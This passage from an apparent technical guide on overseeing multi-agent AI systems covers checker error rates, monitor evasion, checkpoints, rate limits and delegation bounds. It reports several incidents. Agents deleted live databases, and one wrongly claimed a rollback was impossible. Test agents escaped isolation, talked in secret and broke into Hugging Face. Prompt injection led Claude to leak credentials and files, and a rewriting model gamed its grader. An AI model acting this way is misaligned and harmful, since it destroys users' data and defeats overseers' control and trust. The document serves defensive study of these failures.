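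A second checker could catch some of the 17. How many it catches depends on whether the two checkers make the same mistakes and whether a rejection by either one is enough to block an action.

| Checkers | Overeager actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| One | 17 | 4,000 |
| Two independent, either can block | 3 | 8,000 |
| Two independent, both must agree to block | 31 | 16 |
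| Two that make identical mistakes | 17 | 4,000 |

A second checker whose errors are independent of the first's misses 17% of the 17 problems the first one missed, or about three. If it always makes the same mistakes as the first, it misses all 17, and running it doubles the checking without any benefit.

In the exposure formula, a checker reduces the share of actions that are harmful but doesn't change the stop latency. Catching 83% of harmful actions would cut the $12,000 loss in the earlier example to about $2,000. But the 83% is an average over many kinds of mistake. If 200 agents share a fault that the checker doesn't recognise, it will let all 200 continue.

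### Why checkers make the same mistakes

A checker built on the same model as the agent has the same training, so it is likely to have the same knowledge and to interpret vague instructions similarly. If the agent takes "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history, the checker may interpret it the same way. The checker would then be least reliable in the cases where the agent makes mistakes. Different models from one developer may also share many of these tendencies, even if one is smaller.

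Mao and colleagues' experiment gives some support for this, since orchestrators were more likely to stick with a risky answer when the correction came from their own model family. But the experiment tested how orchestrators respond to advice, and an orchestrator may distrust a correction for other reasons.

The test with planted commands allows a more direct calculation, though it compares a model with people. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only six of those. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16, so some commands apparently looked harmless to both. A reviewer who caught the same share of the 17 missed actions in a million would find about one.

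Different instructions can make copies of a model disagree, but that doesn't make them independent. When one model played Turan's three reviewers, the pragmatic one rated 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. The cautious reviewer may stop more of the dangerous actions simply because it stops more actions overall. A danger that the model can't recognize could still get past both.

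Using a model from another developer, or giving the second checker different evidence, should help more. In auto mode, for example, the probe reads tool output that the classifier doesn't receive. A fixed rule is even more independent because it doesn't interpret anything.

### Rules against model judges

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that a model's approval should never be enough by itself. He ran systems in which one model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and kept whichever version scored best. In an early prototype, the rewriting model replaced all the instructions for grading code with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the grader's answers, so it recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. These scores happened to be closer to the human grades than the original scores were, with an average error of 0.92 instead of 0.96, so the system adopted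 the useless version.

Wahi's remedy is to let fixed, mechanical checks overrule the model. A change goes ahead only if it passes the checks and the model approves it, so a change that breaks a rule can't go ahead, however persuasive its explanation. He also separates roles so that no component can both propose and apply a change.

A system that tries version after version will eventually find the judge's weaknesses, even if nobody intends it to. A coding agent at an approval gate usually makes only a few attempts, so Wahi's evidence applies less strongly there. His objection to giving a model the final decision still holds, because most of auto mode's misses came from a model concluding too readily that the user had agreed.

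The objection to rules is that they can't judge intent or context. The same command can delete a branch the user asked to remove or one that a colleague still needs. Sending code to a repository may be routine or a serious leak, depending on who can read the repository and what the code contains. Trębacz and colleagues accept that their reviewer gives up the certainty of rules to make such distinctions. Wahi agrees that some questions need a model, such as whether a new instruction expresses a general principle or only fits one example.

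Rules also depend on the people who write them. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule allowing shell commands, and many of these rules let the agent run almost any program. OpenAI found that its own staff had similar rules.

Rules are best for actions that should be forbidden whatever the user meant, and models are best when the user's intent determines whether an action should be allowed. Checking intent doesn't help if someone has tricked the user into giving a harmful instruction, because the agent is then doing what the user asked, but a fixed limit on where data can go would still work. Claude Code combines rules and a model in roughly this way, since a user's rule against an action applies even if the classifier would have approved it.

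### When the agent is stronger than its checker

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release, reported that these models are becoming harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that let a monitor catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects the trend to continue as models grow more intelligent. Better models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and some kinds of training give them more control over what they do write. OpenAI cautions that these abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor.

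Auto mode's classifier doesn't read the agent's reasoning, so this trend doesn't reduce the evidence it uses. But Anthropic regards monitors that do read the reasoning as a complement to the classifier, because they can detect a bad intention behind an action that looks harmless. If those monitors become less reliable, the classifier has to catch more on its own.

A fast checker must also predict what a stronger agent's action will do. It can recognise a command that deletes a database, but it may miss the flaw in a long program that only a much better model could have written. The published miss rates don't show how large this problem is. The 17% miss rate came from auto mode's first classifier and the agents of early 2026, and stronger agents have appeared since.

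Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at judging both risk and intent, but Turan found that a stronger model brought only a modest gain on the difficult actions he tested. Using the strongest model for every check would also give up much of the speed and savings that made the checker attractive.

Sending the stronger model only the cases that the cheap model flags is cheaper than having it check everything, but it can't correct mistakes in the cases it never sees. Auto mode's quick verdict missed 6.6% of overeager actions, so if 100 in a million actions were overeager, about seven would get through however good the second model was. More will get through if agents' actions become harder for the cheap model to understand. A coordinator can reduce these misses by having the stronger model also check some of the actions that the cheap one passed, starting with those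 that nobody could undo.

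## When can agents act first and be reviewed later?

Claude Code's auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project folder without a prior check, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits afterwards. By the same reasoning, any agent can act first if the coordinator will find a mistake while it is still practical to undo. The coordinator in this section is usually a person, sometimes helped by a model that reads what the agents have done.

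### What can be undone, and for how long

Whether an action can be undone depends as much on where it happens as on what it is. A deleted file is easy to restore if version control has a copy, but may be impossible to recover otherwise.

| Action | Way back | Cost | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code under version control | Restore the old version | Seconds of work | As long as the history exists |
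| Deleting a database that has a grace period | Cancel the deletion | Minutes of work | The end of the grace period |
| Overwriting data that has a daily backup | Restore the backup | Everything entered since the backup | The backup's expiry date |
| Paying the wrong supplier | Ask for the money back | Time, fees and perhaps a dispute | Whenever the supplier refuses |
| Emailing secrets to a stranger | None | | |

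Later review can fully repair a mistake only if

**time to notice + time to decide + time to reverse < undo window**

where the undo window is how long the action stays reversible. Stopping the agents promptly limits the number of mistakes, but it doesn't reverse the ones they have already made.

A coordinator can easily miss the window for undoing an agent's error. According to Railway's *Backups*, the company, which hosts software and databases, keeps scheduled daily backups for six days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. A coordinator who reviews the agents' work once a week may find an error that is seven days old, when the last daily backup from before it has already expired. A weekly backup will still exist, but it may be several days older than the error, so restoring it would also discard good work done before the error.

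A mistake tends to get harder to undo the longer it goes unreviewed. If an agent corrupts a shop's price list on Monday and the staff restore Sunday's backup of the database on Thursday, they lose every order placed since that backup. Restoring only the price list would keep those orders, but customers would already have paid the wrong prices.

### Making mistakes reversible

A coordinator can often make an action reversible by changing where or when it takes effect. Suppose an agent has to revise the prices in an online shop that takes 10,000 orders a day.

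The agent can work on a copy of the price list, which the coordinator compares with the original before swapping it in. If the agent also has to email suppliers about the new prices, it can put the messages in an outbox that sends nothing until the coordinator has checked them, and get on with other work in the meantime. Railway handles changes to a customer's servers and databases in a similar way. The changes collect in a list, and none takes effect until the user has had a chance to review the differences and deploys them (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

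A staged release gives the new prices to 1% of customers first, then perhaps 10%, then everyone. This limits the damage from a fault, but the coordinator learns little if the stage is too short. If a fault affects one order in 100, the staff need about 300 orders for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Receiving that many takes three days at 1% of customers and about seven hours at 10%. In the first hour at 1%, the shop would receive about four orders at the new prices, and probably none of them would show the fault.

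A snapshot is a saved state the coordinator can return to. Neon, a database company, recommends saving the agent's memory together with the database. If the coordinator restores only the database, the agent may carry on as if its earlier changes were still there. Imbue's *Safe Large Refactors with Snapshots* suggests starting a new agent from the snapshot with clearer instructions, which is often easier than undoing the old one's work.

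When an action can't be undone, the coordinator has to rely on compensating actions, which offset the effect without erasing it. The shop can refund customers it overcharged, but they will still remember the overcharge. A compensating action can also go wrong, for example if the agent issues refunds from the wrong list of orders.

### GoEX and the products that followed

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for reviewing language models' actions afterwards. Patil, Zhang and colleagues argue that people usually find it easier to judge a result than the code that will produce it. They accept that this isn't always so, since a reader of an audit report may care how the auditor reached the conclusion.

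The proposal is to let users undo an action wherever possible. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, the system should confine the damage by limiting what the model can reach. For example, a user who would tolerate a pizza delivered to the wrong address but not a banking mistake might let the model order food but not access their bank account.

GoEX is a program that carries out a model's actions and offers two ways to undo them. With reversal, the model writes an undo for each action, and for databases and files GoEX can test the action and its undo in an isolated container. Versioning uses ordinary software instead. A database can hold a change open until the user commits it or rolls it back, and the version-control program Git can keep the earlier state of files. Versioning guarantees that a change can be undone, but other users may have to wait while a database change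 is open. Reversal avoids this wait, but the model's undo may be wrong.

An undo may itself be wrong, and the container doesn't fully remove that risk. For a database, the same model writes the action, the undo and the miniature database used to test them, so one misunderstanding could make all three wrong. For calls to outside services, GoEX records which undos worked, on the principle that the model may be wrong "at most once". Even one failure is too many if the action was important. Developers who need a guarantee can restrict the model to actions with undos they have already approved. Patil and colleagues describe a design but don't measure how often the model's undos work.

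Since then, companies have built much of this into products, mostly by saving old states instead of using a model to work out how to undo changes. Replit, which makes a coding agent, lets users return a whole project to an earlier state with one click. Neon, which supplies the databases, saves each state as a branch that shares unchanged data with the original, so saving is quick and takes little storage. Neon typically keeps up to seven days of history. Replit calls these saved states checkpoints, but they are snapshots in the sense used here, because the agent can continue without anyone checking its work.

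### What should trigger a checkpoint?

A snapshot lets the coordinator restore an earlier state. A checkpoint prompts someone to review the agents' work, and the coordinator can schedule checkpoints in several ways.

| Stop after | What this limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A set time, such as 30 minutes | How long an error goes unseen | A burst of fast actions |
| A number of actions, such as 300 | How many actions each review covers | One disastrous action among the 300 |
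| An amount of change, such as 50 customer records | How much there may be to repair | A small change with large effects |
| A request for a risky action, such as a deletion | Damage from a single action | A danger nobody listed |

For an agent that takes ten actions a minute, a checkpoint every 30 minutes is the same as a checkpoint every 300 actions. If a new model makes the agent ten times faster, a checkpoint every 30 minutes covers 3,000 actions, so ten times as much can go wrong before anyone looks. A checkpoint every 300 actions still covers 300, but it comes every three minutes, and the reviewer may not keep up.

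Accumulated change is often the best guide to how much work a repair would take, and a limit on it doesn't interrupt an agent that is only reading. The coordinator should add up every change, not just compare the start with the end. An agent that wrongly pays out $1,000 and wrongly collects $1,000 has made two mistakes, even though the balance is unchanged.

Only a risk-based checkpoint works against a single destructive command, because the other kinds usually come too late. It acts as a check before action, so it also depends on recognising the danger. Each kind of checkpoint misses some problems, so a coordinator can combine them and stop the agent at whichever comes first.

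### How far apart should checkpoints be?

Frequent checkpoints interrupt the work, while rare ones let mistakes ruin more of it. Suppose each check stops an agent for four minutes, and the agent makes a serious mistake about once in every 400 minutes of work. When a check finds a mistake, the coordinator returns to the previous snapshot and loses everything since then. With *T* minutes of work between checks, the cost as a share of working time is roughly

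**4 / T + T / 400**

| Minutes between checks | Cost of checking | Cost of redoing work | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 40% | 2.5% | 42.5% |
| 20 | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 40 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 80 | 5% | 20% | 25% |

The best interval between checks is the square root of the product of the time a check takes and the average time between mistakes, which here is √(4 × 400), or 40 minutes. Quicker checks should therefore come more often. If automatic tests took 15 seconds and found the same mistakes, the best interval would be ten minutes. A more reliable agent can go longer between checks, but one that makes a quarter as many mistakes should go only twice as long.

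The formula assumes that the coordinator can throw the bad work away. This isn't possible if other agents have used it or customers have seen it, and the repair can take longer than the original work. Suppose the repair takes *T*²/40 minutes, which is 40 minutes after a 40-minute interval and 160 after an 80-minute one. The total overhead at 80 minutes rises from 25% to 45%, and the best interval falls to about 32 minutes. Agents that build on one another's work therefore need more frequent checkpoints than agents that work separately.

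Checks also miss mistakes. If each check catches 80% of the mistakes that reach it, one in five survives the first check and one in 125 survives three. The coordinator should keep several old snapshots, because the latest one may already contain a missed mistake.

Besides taking time, frequent checks can lower an agent's success rate, as Feng and colleagues found on some tasks. One way to avoid this is to let the agent keep working on a copy while someone reviews its last batch. Only the release has to wait for the review, but if the batch turns out to be bad, the agent loses more work than if it had paused.

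### How much does a random sample catch?

A reviewer who can't look at everything can look at a sample. If reviewers examine a random fraction *f* of actions, and recognise a bad one with probability *d* when they see it, they catch each bad action with probability *f* × *d*. On average, the first one they catch is therefore bad action number

**1 / (f × d)**

With *f* at 5% and *d* at 80%, reviewers catch 4% of bad actions, so on average about 25 occur by the time they catch one. Half the time they catch one within the first 17, but about one time in 20 they miss all of the first 73.

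As in the earlier exposure example, rarer mistakes change only how long this takes. If a reviewer checks 30 of the 600 actions that agents take each hour (5%) and one action in 100 is bad, 25 bad actions accumulate in about four hours. If one in 1,000 is bad, that takes about 42 hours. Any delay between an action and its review adds to these times.

The reviewer could check twice as many actions by spending half as long on each. This finds the first bad action sooner as long as *d* stays above 40%, which may be realistic for obvious mistakes but not for subtle ones.

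Sampling works best against a fault that repeats. If a reviewer checks every 25th action and a wrong instruction makes all 600 actions an hour bad, the first bad action comes up for review within two and a half minutes. Sampling is nearly useless against a single catastrophic action, because the reviewer has only a 4% chance of catching it, and then only after it has happened.

Adding risk-based review helps a lot if the coordinator knows roughly which actions are likely to be bad. Suppose 60 of the 600 actions look risky, and these include 80% of the bad ones. The reviewer uses 24 of the 30 reviews on the risky group and the other six on actions picked at random from the remaining 540. This catches about 26% of all bad actions, so the first catch comes at about the fourth bad action instead of the 25th.

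Spending all 30 reviews on the risky group would do slightly better by this measure, since the first catch would come at about the third bad action. But nobody would review the rest, which contain a fifth of the bad actions, so the coordinator would never learn that the risk labels were wrong. An attacker who knew the labels could also hide bad actions there. Six random reviews an hour of that group eventually reveal a danger that nobody thought to list, but slowly, since about 112 bad actions in the group occur by the first catch.

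### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself. Replit had already documented that a rollback also reverses database changes, according to The Stack.

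The snapshot existed, but the agent was not working on a copy. The freeze did not protect the live database because the agent could still change it. Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases, improving its rollback system and starting work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

In April 2026, an agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. PocketOS had a separate test environment, and *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes the agent's later explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only that environment. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so the same command deleted them too.

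The missing checkpoint was a delay between the request to delete and the deletion. Railway, which hosted the database, kept the data for 48 hours when a customer deleted a volume on its website, but deleted the volume at once when a program sent the same request directly. The company already knew of the danger. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a deletion on 13 April, an employee told another customer that the 48-hour window applied only to the website and that the deletion was permanent.

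PocketOS was luckier because Railway also keeps off-site backups for disasters, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer got all its data back. Leib reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive stepped in, although the disruption lasted 30 hours. Much of that time probably went on finding someone who knew the data could be recovered. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs (Railway, 2026).

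Both customers at first wrongly believed their data was gone. A coordinator who relies on undoing actions should practise restoring data beforehand, and shouldn't rely on an agent's claims about what can be restored. A longer grace period would also have helped PocketOS more than a faster reviewer, because nobody can review a deletion within nine seconds, but almost anyone would notice a missing database within 48 hours.

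### OpenAI's 30-minute monitor

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. Within 30 minutes of a session's end, a strong model, at the time GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the whole session, including the agent's written reasoning and tool use, and sends the more serious cases to people. The monitor covered 99.9% of this traffic and had flagged every problem employees reported, as well as some they had not. This is encouraging, but employees' reports are a weak test because they leave out problems nobody noticed.

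With nearly full coverage, if the monitor recognised 80% of bad actions, the sampling formula would put the first catch after an average of 1.25 bad actions, instead of 25. But the remaining 0.1% comes mainly from unusual or local setups rather than a random sample. The monitor has no coverage there, so an agent could repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

The main limit is the delay, which can exceed two hours for a mistake made early in a long session. Review still comes soon enough to reject code before anyone merges it, cancel a deletion with a 48-hour grace period, or change an instruction before the next session. If an agent has exposed a password, staff can replace it to limit how long a thief could use it. But the monitor can't take back a file the agent has uploaded to a public website or prevent an immediate deletion. Those actions need a check beforehand, or the agent should not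 be able to take them.

The monitor was also designed for coding work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents caused a serious incident in another part of the company, where the monitor wasn't running.

### Ten weeks from the first message to the stop

That month, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was not a case of an orchestrator failing to supervise its agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) confirms that the agents were meant to be fully isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate anyway. The incident is relevant here because of how long OpenAI took to notice and stop them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates, with times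 in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents | None |
| Late May | An internal team sees messages and forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handle the July alert don't know how serious this is |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | A shared service fails late on 4 July, and the next day staff find that agents had taken control of it | Staff rebuild it, and tests resume on 7 July |
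| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises another alert | Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Staff link their agents to the break-in | OpenAI blocks new runs of the test |

OpenAI therefore began stopping the activity 68 days after the first message and five and a half hours after the final alert. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for almost six days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the last action to the afternoon of 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut off network access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Wijk and colleagues add that the attack had slowed on 12 July, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended.

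For these tests, OpenAI disabled the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. Its monitors for the agents' written reasoning didn't run either. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI disabled monitoring on purpose, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says only that the reasoning monitors did not run.

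OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, count three times that OpenAI detected a problem and then dismissed it or failed to escalate it. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

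OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of discovering worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a system that automatically stops a test if nobody answers.

Under these rules, a serious problem could continue for about an hour after it is discovered, which is much better than 68 days but still long for fast agents. According to noze, Hugging Face's timeline covers roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or about 160 an hour on average. An hour's delay is acceptable if the agents are working on copies that nobody else uses. When they have access to another company's systems, OpenAI can't count on reversing even the first of those actions, so it needs an automatic limit that takes effect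 before anyone answers the alert.

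## How should rate limits and delegation bounds be set?

A coordinator can calculate an automatic limit from the loss they are prepared to accept. The coordinator in this section is usually a person who sets limits before the work starts, but an orchestrator can set them for its subagents in the same way.

### From an accepted loss to a rate limit

To turn the exposure formula into a rate limit, the coordinator should assume that a fault makes every action harmful and that each action does as much harm as it can:

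**rate limit = accepted loss ÷ (worst harm per action × stop latency)**

Suppose a company will accept a loss of $50,000, the worst action costs $500, and staff need ten minutes to stop the agents. The agents can then take at most 100 actions in those ten minutes, or 10 a minute. This limit applies to the whole fleet, so 200 agents could each act only once every 20 minutes.

That is severe, but a limit based on average harm would give little protection. The 200 agents in the earlier example take 2,000 actions a minute. If a shared fault made every action harmful, half an hour would cost $12 million instead of $12,000.

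The formula should also use a bad-case stop latency. If staff need ten minutes to stop an agent during the day but 50 at night, the night limit is two actions a minute.

Most agents do several kinds of work, and the coordinator has to divide the accepted loss among those kinds. If it allows $40,000 for refunds of up to $500 and $10,000 for emails that cost at most $5 each, the fleet can make eight refunds and send 200 emails every minute. Allowing $50,000 for each kind of work would double the possible loss.

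The formula fails when one action can cost more than the accepted loss. For a database worth $5 million, the formula allows one deletion every 1,000 minutes, but the first deletion would cost 100 times what the company accepts. No rate is low enough, so the coordinator has to make the deletion reversible or prevent the agents from deleting the database.

### The token bucket

Agents often work in bursts. One might read for five minutes and then have 15 edits to make at once, which a strict limit of 10 a minute would hold up for no good reason. The token bucket is a standard algorithm that allows short bursts but still limits the total. Its tokens are permits, not the tokens that language models write. It works like this:

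1. The bucket starts full, for example with 20 tokens.
2. Each action uses up one token before it runs.
3. If the bucket is empty, the action waits or the system refuses it.
4. New tokens arrive at a steady rate, but the bucket never holds more than 20.

A fault may begin when the bucket is full. The agents can then use the 20 stored tokens as well as those that arrive during the ten minutes. To stay within 100 actions, the steady rate *r* has to satisfy

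**20 + 10 × r = 100**

so *r* is eight a minute, or one token every 7.5 seconds.

| Burst allowed | Steady rate per minute | Most actions in ten minutes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 8 | 100 |
| 50 | 5 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

The last row is a fixed quota. Once the agents have taken 100 actions, they can do nothing more until someone refills the bucket. A quota slows the work most, but it limits the loss to $50,000 even if staff take all weekend to respond. The other settings limit the loss to that amount only if staff stop the agents within ten minutes.

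A simpler method is to count actions and reset the counter every ten minutes, but this can let through twice as many as intended. If the limit is 100 and the counter resets at 10:00, a faulty fleet could take 100 actions at 9:59 and another 100 at 10:00.

The coordinator also has to choose whether actions wait for a token or fail when none are left. Waiting is convenient in normal work, but after a fault it leaves a queue of wrong actions that will run as tokens arrive, so staff have to clear the queue before they restart anything. An empty bucket can also serve as an alarm. A runaway fleet attempting 2,000 actions a minute would use up 20 tokens in 0.6 seconds, long before a person noticed.

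### Why the limit must cover the whole fleet

A rate limit on each agent does not cap the total number of actions when agents can start more agents. Suppose each agent may take 10 actions a minute, and each action can lose up to $500. If one agent starts three subagents and each of those starts three more, the 13 agents can take 130 actions a minute and lose $650,000 in ten minutes without any of them exceeding its limit.

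The agents should therefore share one bucket, and every action has to go through it. A gateway like the one in the 1,000-agent proof is a natural place for it. An agent with its own password for an outside service could bypass the gateway, and a limit tied to user accounts fails if agents can open new accounts.

One faulty agent can use up all the tokens in a shared bucket and leave the others idle. Giving each agent a small bucket as well prevents this, because each action then needs a token from both.

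Counting actions is a crude measure of harm. One email may go to a single customer or to 50,000, and one database command may change a single row or all of them. Other quantities are often better, but each has its own blind spot:

| What the limit counts | What it helps against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | A program stuck in a loop | One enormous action |
| Money | Large or repeated payments | Harm without a price, such as a leaked secret |
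| Records | Mass edits and deletions | Damage to one vital record |
| People or systems reached | Mass mailings, faults that spread | Serious harm to one person |

A coordinator can combine several of these limits and allow an action only if it fits under all of them. The bucket can also take more tokens for larger actions, so that an email to 500 people takes 500 tokens. The system must then know an action's size before the action runs, which is easy for a payment but hard for a script. When the size is unclear, the safe course is to take as many tokens as the largest possible action would need.

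### Limits on what agents may do

Rate limits don't determine which actions an agent can take. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes rules for this. Agents could have standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. For high-stakes work, an agent would get access only for the duration of a task that needs it, sometimes with a person's approval. Each permission should also specify the allowed operation, such as reading certain rows, and not just the database.

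Narrow permissions help when an attacker tricks an agent into misusing its valid credentials, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. Narrow permissions also help against honest mistakes, like the one that lost PocketOS its database.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that a delegating agent pass on only the rights the subtask needs, and never more than it has itself. An agent that is competent to use a permission but not to judge who else should have it would need a third party's approval before passing it on.

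Budgets need a stricter rule than permissions, because copying a budget increases the total that can be spent. If an agent with $100 starts three subagents and gives each a separate $100 budget, the four can spend $400. If the parent instead divides its $100 among them, the total stays at $100 however many subagents it starts.

The number of subagents needs a cap as well, because a cap on depth alone still allows a large fleet. If each agent can start ten subagents, three levels below the first agent bring the total to 1,111 agents. A cap on the total is easier to reason about.

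*Agent-Native Applications* puts such limits in a file that a separate program enforces. In its sample, a coordinating agent can have at most three subagents, two levels of delegation and 25 tool calls. The whole application is limited to $1, three minutes and 40 language model calls. The coordinating agent may request changes, but ordinary software checks each request against the file, and the agent cannot edit the file to give itself more power.

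David Luo and Alberto Leon-Garcia, who designed it, ran three applications 25 times each, deliberately showing every agent all the tools. The agents attempted 187 actions outside their permissions, and the software blocked all of them. In another 75 runs without this fault, they attempted 16 such actions. Luo and Leon-Garcia don't regard this as a security test, since nobody was trying to break the system. The runs do show that agents will try tools they can see, so it isn't enough to tell them what they may use.

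*AESP* (2026) applies Tomašev and colleagues' framework to payments, giving a person final authority over an agent's spending. Both are mainly designs, and Tomašev and colleagues leave the implementation to others.

### Authority that runs out

A coordinator can also give an agent authority that expires unless someone renews it. If each grant lasts ten minutes, the agent loses its authority within ten minutes of the last renewal, even if the coordinator is asleep or the kill switch is broken. This makes the stop latency in the rate formula much easier to guarantee.

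But renewals take the reviewer's attention. Twenty agents with separate ten-minute permissions would need 120 renewals an hour, four times what the reviewer in the earlier example could handle. One ten-minute permission for the whole fleet would need only six. Renewing everything automatically would save the reviewer's time but remove the protection.

Tomašev and colleagues want the system to cancel an agent's access as soon as its behaviour looks suspicious, rather than wait for the next renewal. They also want it to cancel any access the agent has passed on, because otherwise a subagent could keep working after its parent had lost access.

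### Limits in current products

Anthropic describes limits of this kind in three products. On the claude.ai website, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers and can't reach the user's computer. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files but write only in its workspace, and blocks network access unless the user allows it. Claude Cowork, which is for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user chooses. The user can make a folder read-only, or let Claude change files but not delete them. Each session also gets its own limited access token, which Anthropic's system can revoke without affecting the user's own token.

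In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among ordinary setup steps, an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, only a limit on what Claude could access, such as blocking the network or hiding the credentials file, would have stopped it.

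Limits on which addresses an agent can reach can be looser than they look, because approving an address approves everything the agent can do there. Cowork had to allow connections to Anthropic's own service, since Claude can't run without it. Outside researchers reported an attack in which a file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account through an approved address. The system now accepts only requests with that session's own token.

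Bui writes that in the coding agent OpenDev, a subagent gets a short list of safe tools if the developer doesn't specify any. This is a sensible default because a developer will soon notice if a subagent can't do its job, but may never notice if it has more access than it needs.

### When the coordinator doesn't answer

Every limit needs a rule for what agents do if they ask for more and nobody replies. They stop if their permission expires without renewal, but carry on if the coordinator has only a veto. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a version of the veto for some paid tasks, in which the system accepts the work unless the client challenges it within a set period. If the client can check only 5% of the results, the other 95% become final without anyone looking at them.

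Letting agents continue by default was dangerous at OpenAI in July 2026, when the tests ran for five and a half hours after the final alert. The attack on Hugging Face was already over, but at the attack's average pace, the agents could have taken nearly 900 more actions in that time.

Stopping can do more harm than continuing. If an agent that controls the cooling in a vaccine store loses contact with its operator, switching the cooling off would ruin the stock, while keeping the last approved temperature would probably do no harm. An agent that stopped halfway through moving customer records between two databases might leave some records in neither.

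An agent often has options besides stopping at once or carrying on as before. A drone that loses contact can fly home, and a software agent can finish the record it is moving before it pauses. A system can also keep some of its functions running when a component fails. The first version of Anthropic's Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so the product froze if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the part that talks to the user outside the machine and kept the part that runs code inside. Claude can now help with the fault without being able to act on the user's files.

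Tomašev and colleagues would let the system reassign reversible tasks that fail, but stop the work or escalate to a person when an important task can't be undone. If that person isn't answering, escalation won't resolve the problem, but a fixed quota will still limit what the agents do. They can continue working through a short silence, but after 100 actions they stop or move to a safe state, whichever the coordinator chose beforehand.

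### What an overloaded superior really controls

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who has no time to learn about a proposal does best to approve it, as long as the subordinate knows more and wants roughly the same things. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the superior keeps the formal authority.

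In their model, the superior learns which project is best with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. The superior's favourite project is worth *B* to her. If the subordinate chooses instead, she gets a fraction α of that on average, which is high when their interests match. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, she can expect

**E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B**

Suppose *B* is $100 and the subordinate is informed 90% of the time.

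| | Superior informed half the time | Superior informed 5% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interests match well (α = 0.8) | $86 | $73 |
| Interests match poorly (α = 0.2) | $59 | $22 |

The overloaded superior leaves about 86% of decisions to the subordinate, compared with 45% for the one who is informed half the time. This does her serious harm only if their interests differ. She also leaves more decisions to the subordinate when they are urgent, because she has no time to investigate.

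Aghion and Tirole also find an advantage in overload. Subordinates whose superior seldom overrules them work harder to find good projects, so the best organisation always has somewhat overloaded superiors. This probably matters less for a language model, which doesn't need that incentive to work.

A more important assumption is that a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing. Language models often fail to do this, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists fabricated answers and misstated confidence among their common faults. Suppose the uninformed agent proposes a project anyway, and an uninformed choice loses $1,000. With well-matched interests, the overloaded superior's expected gain of $73 becomes a loss of about $22, while the better-informed superior still gains $36. Approving every proposal is therefore reasonable only if the agent can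 recognize when it is uninformed and says so.

In the model, the superior can also overrule a proposal before it takes effect. A coordinator who reads about an action afterwards has lost some of the formal authority too.

### Free choice up to a cap

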